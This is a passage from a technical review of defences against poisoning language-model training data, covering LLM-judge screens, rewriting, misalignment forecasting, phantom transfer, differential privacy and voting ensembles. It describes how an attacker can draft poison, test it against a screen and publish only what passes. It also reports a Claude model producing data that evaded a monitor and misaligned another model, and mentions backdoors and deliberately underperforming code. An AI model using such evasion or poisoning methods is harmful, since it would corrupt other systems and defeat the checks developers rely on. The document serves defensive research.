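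A language model acting as a judge can read for meaning. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini search 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and then remove whatever matched them. In a stronger version, they told the judge the attack's method and target. They tried this on a dataset about Israeli dishes, which earlier researchers had built to change a model's behaviour through harmless-looking answers. The informed judge found all of the poison, while the word filter found none. In another test, otherwise ordinary quiz answers contained a hidden code. A GPT-5 judge given the codebook removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 normal ones.

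Judges have more trouble when no single example is objectionable. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on advice that was right in its own setting, such as encouraging researchers to keep and share their data. A judge had already removed the few examples that looked misaligned, generally under 1%. The models then applied the advice in settings where it was wrong, such as handling an app's user data. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model. Training on examples of selecting farm animals by sex raised the share of misaligned answers to questions about fairness between men and women from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

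The researchers wrote each test question as a counterpart to a training example, so these rates are probably close to a worst case. But general alignment tests barely detected the change. If an attacker used this effect deliberately, the training examples would contain nothing for a judge to flag.

### A 99% screen on a billion documents

Suppose an attacker has placed 25,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion. The developer's screen catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

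| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24,750 | about 1,000,000 |
| Passed | 250 | about 999,000,000 |

The 250 that pass are as many as the pretraining experiments needed for a working backdoor. Among the flagged documents, the share that is really poison is

24,750 / (24,750 + 999,975) ≈ 2.4%.

Whether the low share matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all removes only a thousandth of the corpus, but some kinds of text may lose more than others. In the fine-tuning data that Draganov and colleagues tested, the word filter responded to the formatting of computer code, so deleting everything it flagged would remove a disproportionate amount of code.

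It is harder for a developer to tell whether an attack took place. Inspectors would read about 41 flagged documents for each poisoned one, and the total number of flags wouldn't reveal the attack, since the attack raises it by only about 2.5%. For half of the flagged documents to be poison, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0025%. Real screens can have much higher rates. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean fine-tuning dataset, and at that rate it would flag 78 million documents in a corpus of a billion.

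All of this assumes that the attacker didn't know which of the 25,000 documents would pass. An attacker who can run the screen, or a close copy of it, could draft 25,000 documents, discard the 24,750 that it flags and publish the other 250. The same amount of poison would reach training, but the screen's recall on the published documents would be zero, and the flagged documents would contain no poison for an inspector to find. Drafting 2.5 million documents would give the attacker 25,000 that pass. Fewer drafts would probably be enough, because the attacker could learn from the ones that pass what kind of writing gets through.

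*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which a Claude model practised against a monitor similar to the company's production ones. With enough attempts, the Claude model wrote data, mostly fiction and role-play, that passed the monitor and made a small research model misaligned.

An outsider may be able to practise getting past a screen without stealing anything. Some filters are public, and a fine-tuning service that accepts or rejects each upload shows the attacker which attempts work. Developers can keep their screens private, limit the number of uploads and avoid explaining rejections. They should also measure recall against people or models who are trying to beat the screen, and report how many attempts they allowed, because recall on a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence of how well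 the screen will catch an attacker who can practise.

### Rewriting every example

Rewriting the data removes the need to find the poison. A language model rewrites every example, and training uses only the new versions. This works if the attack depends on exact wording or on openly harmful content that the rewriter will tone down. It does little against poison that works through its meaning, such as the brand comparisons that Graf and colleagues tested, because a good rewrite preserves meaning.

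Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, proposed open-book benign rewriting (OBBR), a version in which the rewriter also receives examples of safe text. For each training example, the software uses embeddings to find the three most similar passages in a collection of benign text. It gives these to the rewriter along with the training example and an instruction to remove any malicious intent. The rewriter was an open 8-billion-parameter model modified so that it would not refuse to handle harmful text. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual on the rewritten set.

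The paper includes a proof that the safe passages make a benign rewrite more likely. It treats the rewriter as being in either a benign state B or a malicious state M, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(B | with b) / P(M | with b) = [P(b | B) / P(b | M)] × P(B | without b) / P(M | without b).

Halloran and Bhatt assume the ratio in square brackets is greater than 1 because the passages come from a benign collection. The conclusion follows immediately, so the proof depends almost entirely on that assumption. The proof doesn't show how large the improvement is, and it concerns only whether the rewritten text is benign, so it doesn't help against poison that already looked benign.

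Halloran and Bhatt tested five existing backdoor attacks on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three attacks used a single fixed trigger: a made-up word, a phrase about OpenAI or a line giving the current year. The other two used several triggers, and one of these inserted all its triggers at once. Each training set had 800 examples, 400 of them poisoned to make the model answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. The attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that the model did not refuse.

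| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| OBBR | 30.7% |
| Same rewriter and instruction, no safe passages | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| CleanGen (filters the trained model's output) | 49.0% |
| CROW (changes the fine-tuning procedure) | 68.6% |

The paper reports an average safety gain of 58.8%. This is the relative fall in the attack success rate, from 74.6% to 30.7%, or about 44 percentage points, not the share of all attacks that the defence stopped. The backdoors still worked on about three in ten triggered requests, so the defence weakened them without removing them. The attack success rate after the defence varied widely, from 16.5% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 44.6% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Plain paraphrasing alone achieved about three quarters of the improvement.

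It is unclear whether the test conditions make the defence look better or worse than it is. A rewriter that cleaned 90% of the 400 poisoned examples would leave 40, about as many as some backdoors need, so the defence might do better against a smaller attack. But all five attacks are older than the defence, and none was designed to survive rewriting.

Halloran and Bhatt's other headline figure is a 38.5% increase in running time, which they measured for one attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, using a single graphics processor and averaging ten runs. The total time for rewriting, training and answering the test prompts rose from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes. Rewriting took 1.13 minutes, while training without the defence took 4.38 minutes for five passes through the data, or under a minute per pass. Pretraining usually passes over most text only once, so rewriting everything could take about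 as much computing time as training when the rewriting model and the trained model are the same size. It would take relatively less if the trained model were much larger.

OBBR also helped against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt recreated a dataset from Bowen and colleagues in which 2% of 5,000 examples teach a model to answer harmful requests. Before training on this data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 2.1% of the requests on a standard test, with one answer allowed per request. It answered 72.0% after training on the poisoned data and 33.4% after training on the OBBR version. Paraphrasing did not help this model (73.3%), presumably because a paraphrased harmful answer is still harmful.

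Rewriting could also damage good data. To check, the researchers rewrote LIMA, a small, clean instruction dataset, trained the four models on the rewritten version and ran seven standard benchmarks. Average scores with OBBR were the same as with the original data or up to 2.4 points higher. This suggests that OBBR does little harm to short instructions, but the benchmarks would not reveal whether rewriting had removed rare facts or flattened the style of longer documents.

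### Forecasting misalignment from a dataset

A judge that reads one example at a time can miss patterns that are clear across a thousand examples. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict a dataset's effect on a model by considering the dataset as a whole. Their forecasters received a description of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, and estimated the probability that training would noticeably increase that misbehaviour.

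To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 types of misbehaviour. Each test had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and each model answered every question 20 times. They counted a misbehaviour as emerging if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning produces. Some datasets taught a specific flaw through examples that had passed a safety monitor, some were harmless, and others were real fine-tuning data that the researchers had mixed with bad examples.

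Asking leading language models for the probability that misbehaviour would emerge worked badly. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour emerged than to one where it did not. The 17 models they prompted scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Their own forecaster reached 0.801. It has GPT-5 explore the dataset and report any corrupting patterns, and another model then scores how coherently those patterns push towards each type of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines four numbers:

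- the score for the misbehaviour in question;
- the highest score for any misbehaviour, as a measure of how broadly corrupting the data is;
- how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs;
- how often the target model already misbehaved in this way before training.

Among the dataset scores, the second number contributed most to the forecasts, which fits earlier findings that a narrow flaw in the data can make a model worse in general. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, which is modest accuracy for deciding whether to train. Memorising particular datasets does not explain this score, because the test cases combined new datasets with five models stronger than any used to build the forecaster.

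Chen and colleagues then used the forecaster to clean data. In each round, the forecaster predicts which misbehaviours the dataset will cause, and a classifier checks every example for those misbehaviours and removes the ones that show them. The rounds stop when the predicted risk is no higher than for harmless data. On a test set of 1,000 examples, half of them bad, the forecasts helped the classifier find more of the bad ones, particularly coding answers in which an assistant deliberately underperformed.

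They also tried forecast-guided cleaning on 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset. All the examples had passed a content filter. On the multiple-choice tests, forecast-guided cleaning added the least misalignment for all four models they trained, tying with an ordinary classifier on one. Deleting a random half of the data was usually the worst option. Results were mixed when they compared forecast-guided cleaning with randomly deleting as many examples as the forecaster had removed, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right examples.

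The evidence from open-ended conversations is even weaker. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after forecast-guided cleaning and by 0.13 with no cleaning, and the error bars overlapped.

Forecasting is also poorly suited to backdoors so far. The multiple-choice tests contain no trigger, so the forecaster learned to predict misbehaviour that appears without one. Forecasting also depends on a model detecting a pattern in a sample of 100 to 200 of 1,000 examples, which is easy when a tenth of the data is bad. In the classifier attack that needed about 32 poisoned examples among 8,000, a sample of 200 would contain fewer than one poisoned example on average, although the auditing model can also search the data.

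### Phantom transfer

Phantom transfer is the strongest evidence against relying on any of these methods. Draganov and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love some target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests briefly. They removed every answer that mentioned anything related to the target, using about 100 word patterns and then three passes by a GPT-5.1-mini judge. The remaining answers look like plain, terse replies, such as the name of the author of *Jane Eyre* or a temperature conversion. Models trained on them still came to favour the target, even models from a different family than the teacher.

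The researchers asked the model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on equally short answers from a teacher without the secret instruction almost never named it.

They then defended the data in ways no real developer could. They told a judge exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, gave the word-frequency filter a clean copy of the same dataset for comparison, and had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. On a smaller set of attacks, they also tried four embedding-based filters and a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. They count 11 defences in all, including a control that deletes a random tenth of the data. The table shows how often two models named the target after three of these defences were applied.

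| Model and target | Random tenth deleted | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

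The informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the data, although all of it was poisoned. The attackers had already used the same model, with much the same information, to discard anything suspicious, which makes the low rate less surprising. This is the problem described earlier, where an attacker can test data against the screen. It is surprising that the poisoned data still worked after everything recognisable had been removed. The word filters flagged 4% to 5% of the data, about the same share as they flag in clean data.

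Paraphrasing cut the Reagan attack on GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%, a larger effect than the "marginal" one Draganov and colleagues describe. But no target in the table fell to zero, and the smaller model named the United Kingdom more often after paraphrasing. Only the classifier trained on the poison itself stopped an attack completely, and it did so for the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini but none of the other three.

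Nobody knows exactly what transmits the preference. The researchers suggest that models learn shared associations in pretraining between subtle wording habits and particular subjects, which would explain why the effect transfers across model families and survives paraphrasing. OBBR has not been tested against this attack, but there is little reason to expect it to do much better than paraphrasing did, because its rewriter looks for malicious intent and the terse answers contain none.

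The attack has clear limits, and its success depends partly on the target. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the share of answers naming the figure rose by at least 10 percentage points for only 6 of them in the two smaller versions of Gemma 3, and for 11 in the largest. The attack worked well for Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela but not at all for Pablo Picasso or George Orwell. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher when the target was love for Stalin, perhaps because it would not fully adopt the role.

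The effect also depends on how open-ended the requests are. A Gemma model trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests, such as telling a story, named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended requests. A backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan made models favour Catholicism, survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much worse.

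For a developer, the most important limit on phantom transfer is that it depends on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, since both were 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with a rare trigger. A likely reason is that clean examples never contain the rare trigger, so they don't weaken what the model has learned about it, whereas every clean answer counteracts a general preference.

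The main experiments used data that was entirely poisoned, and the backdoor version used data that was half poisoned. An attacker who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could reach those shares, but one who posts comments on the web could not poison nearly that much of a pretraining corpus. For this attack, the number of poisoned documents is the wrong measure of an attacker's budget, and it makes more sense to limit the share of the data that comes from any one teacher model. The study does not establish what share would be safe.

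A similar problem appears in training data for agents, even without a chosen target. For *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, including some harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these records leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of a test scenario, up from 4.6% before training. Dixit then had Gemini remove every harmful action from the records and trained a fresh copy of the model on them, which leaked in 24.6% of runs.

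Changing how the records were produced had a larger effect. The rate was 15.5% when Gemini wrote harmless records from the start, 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them, and 7.3% with a public tool-use dataset. Dixit concludes that the bad intent is spread through the whole record, but deleting steps also changes a record's structure, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment covers one model and one version of the test prompt, and the fine-tuned models showed no scheming in other tests. Still, a developer who inspected the cleaned records would have found nothing wrong with them, and would have needed to know what instructions Gemini had received to detect the problem.

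## Limiting what one document can change during training

When screening misses poisoned data, a developer can still limit how much the model learns from any one training example. But this limit also reduces the influence of clean examples, and an attacker can overcome it by supplying more poisoned ones.

### Clipping each example's gradient

For each update during training, the software takes a batch of B examples and computes a gradient for every example. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction and strength in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on that example. The software averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

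new weights = old weights − η · (g₁ + … + g_B) / B,

where η is the learning rate. Some gradients are much longer than others. In a batch of 1,000, one gradient of length 500 can move the weights as far as 500 gradients of length 1 that all point the same way.

Gradient clipping per example prevents this. The developer chooses a threshold C, and the software shortens any longer gradient to length C without changing its direction:

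clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If the software always divides by the same B, adding one example now moves the average by at most C/B. With C = 1 and B = 1,000, the long gradient's contribution to the average falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

Most training runs already clip the averaged gradient, mainly to keep training stable. This makes the whole update smaller but leaves each example's share of it unchanged, so it is not a substitute for clipping each example's gradient separately.

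Even clipping per example limits only one update, not the final model. Suppose a poisoned example appears only in the first batch. It moves the weights by at most ηC/B, but the software then computes every later gradient at slightly different weights, so the clean examples also produce slightly different updates. If moving the weights by a distance d changes each gradient by at most L · d, the difference after T updates can be as large as

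(ηC/B) · (1 + ηL)^(T−1).

With ηL = 0.01, the original difference could grow by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 updates in the worst case. Later clean data may well shrink it instead, but clipping alone cannot guarantee that.

Small updates in the same direction add up. If 250 poisoned examples all push the same way, they can contribute up to 250 · ηC/B, whether they arrive together or one per batch. Clean gradients partly cancel because they point in many directions. The sum of n unrelated gradients of length C is only about C√n long, so 250 aligned poisoned gradients can match about 62,500 unrelated clean ones. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed fewer poisoned examples in total when they were spread thinly across batches.

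### Differential privacy

Adding random noise to the clipped gradients makes it possible to limit an example's effect on the finished model. The method comes from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It ensures that an analysis would give almost the same range of results with or without any one record. The standard version for neural networks, DP-SGD, dates from 2016 and works as follows:

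1. Clip each example's gradient to length C.
2. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the sum. The noise for each weight follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
3. Calculate how much one example could have affected the result of each update, and combine these amounts over the whole run.

The noise makes it hard to tell from an update whether a particular example was in the batch. This is true whatever the weights were before the update, so the guarantee also covers an early example's indirect effects on later updates. The third step, accounting, combines the guarantees for each update into one for the whole run.

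Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one example, and S any set of possible trained models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound from the first term alone doesn't hold. If δ = 0, the guarantee is pure ε-privacy.

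To apply this to poisoning, let S be the set of models with a particular backdoor. Suppose training on clean data would produce such a model once in a million runs. Under pure ε-privacy with ε = 2, an attacker who changes one example can multiply that probability by at most e² ≈ 7.4, to about 7.4 in a million.

For k changed examples, imagine changing them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so all k together multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 2 and k = 250, this factor is e^500, or about 10^217. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound is empty. In the one-in-a-million case, it is already empty at seven changed examples. To keep the factor to 10 at k = 250, the developer would need

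ε = ln(10) / 250 ≈ 0.009,

which is more than 200 times smaller than 2.

When the bound is empty, the guarantee does not rule out the attack, but the attack may still fail. Ma and colleagues (2019) used the same reasoning to bound how much an attacker can reduce the expected penalty for missing their goal. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, describe that bound as loose, so real training may resist more poison than the formula guarantees.

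### What counts as one example

In e^(kε), k is the number of units of protection, and the developer chooses what a unit is. In VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model from Google, a unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

An attacker's documents may be longer than one sequence. At 1,680 tokens each, the average length Souly and colleagues used, 250 poisoned documents would fill more than 400 sequences. Google also repeated some documents, up to seven times but fewer than three times for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. A 1,680-token document needs at least two sequences, so seven copies would normally fill 14 or more.

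With δ above zero, the bound for k changed units gains an extra term:

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With VaultGemma's figures, this term alone exceeds 1 at k = 13. This general formula could therefore give no guarantee even for a single long document that Google happened to repeat seven times. A calculation specific to VaultGemma's training procedure might give a tighter bound.

Making the whole document the unit of protection would solve the problem of length and repetition. The software would combine the gradients from all parts and copies of a document in a batch, clip the combined gradient once, and do the accounting per document. But 250 poisoned documents would still count as 250 units.

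A stronger choice is to treat all text from one source as a unit. If a contractor writes 250 poisoned examples, those examples count as one unit, and ε = 2 again limits the factor to 7.4. This suits fine-tuning data, where the developer can know who supplied each example. However, it also limits honest suppliers. If each website were one unit, all of Wikipedia could have no more influence than a single blog.

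Attackers can defeat this protection on the open web by using false identities. If an attacker registers 250 domains or accounts, the software counts them as 250 sources, and k is back to 250. Comments are even harder to deal with. Text that one person posts under articles on hundreds of websites would appear to come from hundreds of honest publishers, unless the developer separates comments from articles and can trace them to their authors.

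### What VaultGemma's guarantee costs

VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614, so the typical noise in any one direction was about 0.6 times the most that a single sequence could contribute. But noise was added to about a billion weights, which made the total length of the noise vector roughly 19,000 times that maximum. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences to keep the useful signal from being lost in the noise.

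Over 100,000 updates, that is about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. At the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would train on 20 billion tokens, although developers often train small models on far more. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, lists less stable training as another drawback of the noise.

The finished model was much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy. The technical report also compares the finished model with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019.

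| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The largest gap is in general knowledge. Google's researchers put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

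The researchers tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma and some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. This suggests that single sequences left little trace in the model. It is much weaker evidence about backdoors, which depend on a pattern shared by many documents, and the technical report contains no backdoor test.

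VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it was released, and no larger one seems to have replaced it. In a June Google talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

### Tests against backdoors

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) ran the most direct test on a language model using *Amulet*, their software library for studying how defences affect different attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 67,349 training examples to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned examples by inserting a nonsense word as the trigger and changing the label to the one the attacker wanted. The table gives the attack success rate, with one classification per test review, averaged over five runs.

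| Poisoned examples | No defence | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Differential privacy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | nearly 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy stopped a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned examples, which otherwise worked almost every time, but gave no protection when there were 3,367. Waheed and colleagues suggest that a small number of poisoned examples behave like outliers, which clipping and noise can suppress, while thousands of them have gradients that share a direction. Accuracy on clean reviews was 95.8% without poison or differential privacy, and fell by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

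At 67 examples, the defence did far better than the formal guarantee. Even with ε = 1, the group bound is e^67, or about 10^29, which is too large to rule anything out. The looser setting worked almost as well as the strict one, which suggests that much of the benefit didn't come from a strict privacy guarantee. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of smaller models that attributed the benefit to clipping alone, but they did not test clipping without noise.

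This result is promising for small attacks on classifiers, but hard to apply to a chatbot. The test used one trigger, and the model chose between two labels instead of writing text. The training set stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. The defence began to fail somewhere between 67 and 673 poisoned examples. That range includes the 250 documents that were enough for the attacks in the pretraining experiments, but the tasks are too different to say whether the defence would stop those attacks.

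A much simpler defence, deleting out-of-place words from the training data and the test reviews, did better against the larger attacks. It kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every number of poisoned examples tested. Like the word filters used for screening, it depends on the trigger being an unusual word.

Earlier results on image classifiers were mixed. Razmi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on handwritten digits and small photographs, putting a patch on images from one class and giving them the label of another. At ε = 1, the defence stopped the attack when they poisoned no more than a tenth of that class, but accuracy fell by about 10%. As they poisoned more images, the attack success rate rose. (In the same study, voting among separately trained models could work even better, without any noise.)

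The results depended heavily on the training settings, which Razmi and colleagues think explains why earlier studies disagreed. With a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping, the backdoor could remain strong while the model learned little else. They speculate that under those conditions the trigger patch, which was identical in every poisoned image, was easier to learn than the varied appearance of real objects. Waheed and colleagues also cite work on simpler models in which differentially private training made poisoning more damaging. A developer who uses differential privacy as a defence therefore needs to test it with the actual model and training settings.

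### Rare facts and the choice of cap

Capping each example's influence affects rare knowledge as well as poison. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics, chosen to cover products and models newer than GPT-J's pretraining data. They then gave the model the titles of these articles, had it write its own versions, and used another model to check the claims against the originals.

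Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct on average. At ε = 8, the figure was 31.6%, slightly below the 32.9% that GPT-J scored before fine-tuning, so the private model had learned few if any of the new facts. It made false claims in place of the facts it had failed to learn. In further experiments, a fact had to appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it. VaultGemma also produced a smaller share of correct claims than the ordinary Gemma models.

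Limiting how much each document can change a model could suppress true but obscure facts before it suppresses an attacker's documents. An obscure fact may appear in only three documents, while an attacker may plant 250.

Halder and colleagues studied a similar trade-off mathematically. In their September 2026 paper, they trained small language models on data with different poisoned shares and compared each with a clean model of the same size, using perplexity on clean text. If ρ is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

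Δ ≈ A · ρ^a,

where A and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. At a standard amount of training for each size, both rose with model size. The exponent a was generally not a whole number. That is odd, because if poison shifts the best weights smoothly, the damage should grow with the square of ρ when ρ is small.

To explain this, they built a regression model simple enough to solve exactly. In its clean data, much of the useful information comes from rare, extreme examples. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. A cap τ truncates what each example can contribute, and the poison grows with the cap, as if the attacker always used the full allowance. When the number of training examples is only a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, the extra error is

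extra error ≈ K₁ · τ^(−q) + K₂ · ρ · τ²,

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. The first term is the damage from truncating clean examples, which shrinks as the cap rises. The second is the damage from poison, which grows. The best cap is proportional to ρ^(−1/(q+2)), and the error at that cap is proportional to ρ^(q/(q+2)).

For q = 2, the smallest achievable error is proportional to √ρ, so removing 99% of the poison reduces the error only tenfold. If clean data is plentiful compared with the number of parameters, the exponent of ρ becomes 2 − 2/q, which is 1 for q = 2, and the same removal reduces the error a hundredfold. This is because each parameter then has many clean examples to dilute the poison, whereas a single poisoned example can determine a parameter's value when clean examples are scarce.

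The best cap depends on the poisoned share ρ, which a developer doesn't know. When q = 2 and data is scarce, a developer who overestimates ρ by a factor of 100 would set the cap at about a third of its best value and unnecessarily lose information from clean documents.

These formulas can't supply a clipping threshold for a real language model. The cap in the regression model applies to simple statistics of each example, not to gradients, and Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis. They also measured only quality on clean text and did not test backdoors. A backdoor may hardly affect that quality, so a cap that gives the best quality could still let a backdoor through.

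### Dropping examples by their loss or gradient

Other methods try to find suspicious examples during training and drop them or reduce their weight, while keeping the rest at full weight. Li and colleagues list several such defences in their survey of multi-modal models. Researchers developed most of the early ones for classifiers.

One signal of a poisoned example is its loss, the model's error on that example. Trimmed-loss training, which Shen and Sanghavi proposed in 2019, repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss, since wrongly labelled examples tend to fit badly with the rest. Anti-backdoor learning, from 2021, instead looks for examples whose loss falls unusually fast, because models easily learn a simple link between a trigger and a fixed response. A poisoned example may have a high loss early in training and a very low one later, so either method can miss it by checking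 at the wrong time.

A developer who drops high-loss text when training a language model would lose some of the most informative clean data, because rare names, unusual dialects and difficult mathematics also have a high loss. The developer could also miss fluent poison that expresses an ordinary-looking opinion, since its loss may be average throughout.

Gradients contain more information than the loss because they also have a direction. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes experiments in which poisoned examples had larger gradients than clean ones and pointed in different directions. Researchers have since used this idea to build filters for fine-tuning language models, including GraCeFul and GradSentry, both cited in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). As with any other screen, an attacker can test poisoned data against these filters in advance, and the filters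 do not limit the effect of any poison they miss.

Blocking one harmful direction in the gradient may not be enough either, even when the developer knows what to block. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 examples that taught it an "evil" character trait. The model scored 90.0 for the trait after this training, and 89.6 when they removed the part of the gradient along an internal direction associated with the trait, so it must have learned the trait in other ways.

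Inoculation prompting, another defence in the same study, reduced the score to 1.2. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, which makes the model less likely to show it when nobody asks. Removing the same part of the gradient made almost no difference to this defence, with a score of 1.1. The experiment tested a general trait, not a backdoor, and the researchers knew which trait they wanted to prevent. A developer facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know what to write in the instruction.

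## Training separate models and letting them vote

Clipping and noise limit how much one document can change a model. A developer can instead train many models and use each document to train only one of them. If the models vote on every answer, an attacker must corrupt enough of them to change the result, and the developer can prove how many poisoned documents that would take.

### From a lead in votes to a certificate

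Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Software computes a number from each training example with a hash function and uses it to assign the example to a shard.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard.
3. All the models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes becomes the output.

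Each example's shard depends only on the example itself, because if the software dealt examples out in order, one inserted example could push every later one into a different shard. Levine and Feizi also sorted the examples within each shard and fixed the random seeds, so that a shard whose contents haven't changed always produces the same model.

Suppose the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂. One added example changes one shard. In the worst case, that shard's model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k such changes the lead is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the winner is safe if

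V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

If 480 of 500 models choose one answer and 10 choose the runner-up, the lead is 470 and k is 234, because 235 changed votes could tie the two answers at 245 each. The certificate for that answer therefore guarantees that no attacker who adds 234 examples or fewer could have changed it. If a fixed rule for breaking ties favours the original winner, k rises to 235.

The proof holds for any kind of poison, including gibberish, persuasive opinions and techniques nobody has invented yet. It can also cover hundreds of poisoned examples, where differential privacy's general bound is usually too weak to guarantee anything.

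The certificate counts replacing an example as two changes, because a replacement removes one example and adds another, possibly in different shards. The 234 changes above therefore cover only 117 replacements. The certificate is also based on whether the models agree, not on whether they are correct, so a wrong answer shared by 480 models would still be certified.

### More shards, weaker models

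With 500 shards, k can't be much above 250 even if every model agrees. A developer who wants a larger k needs more shards, which leaves each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

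| Images | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

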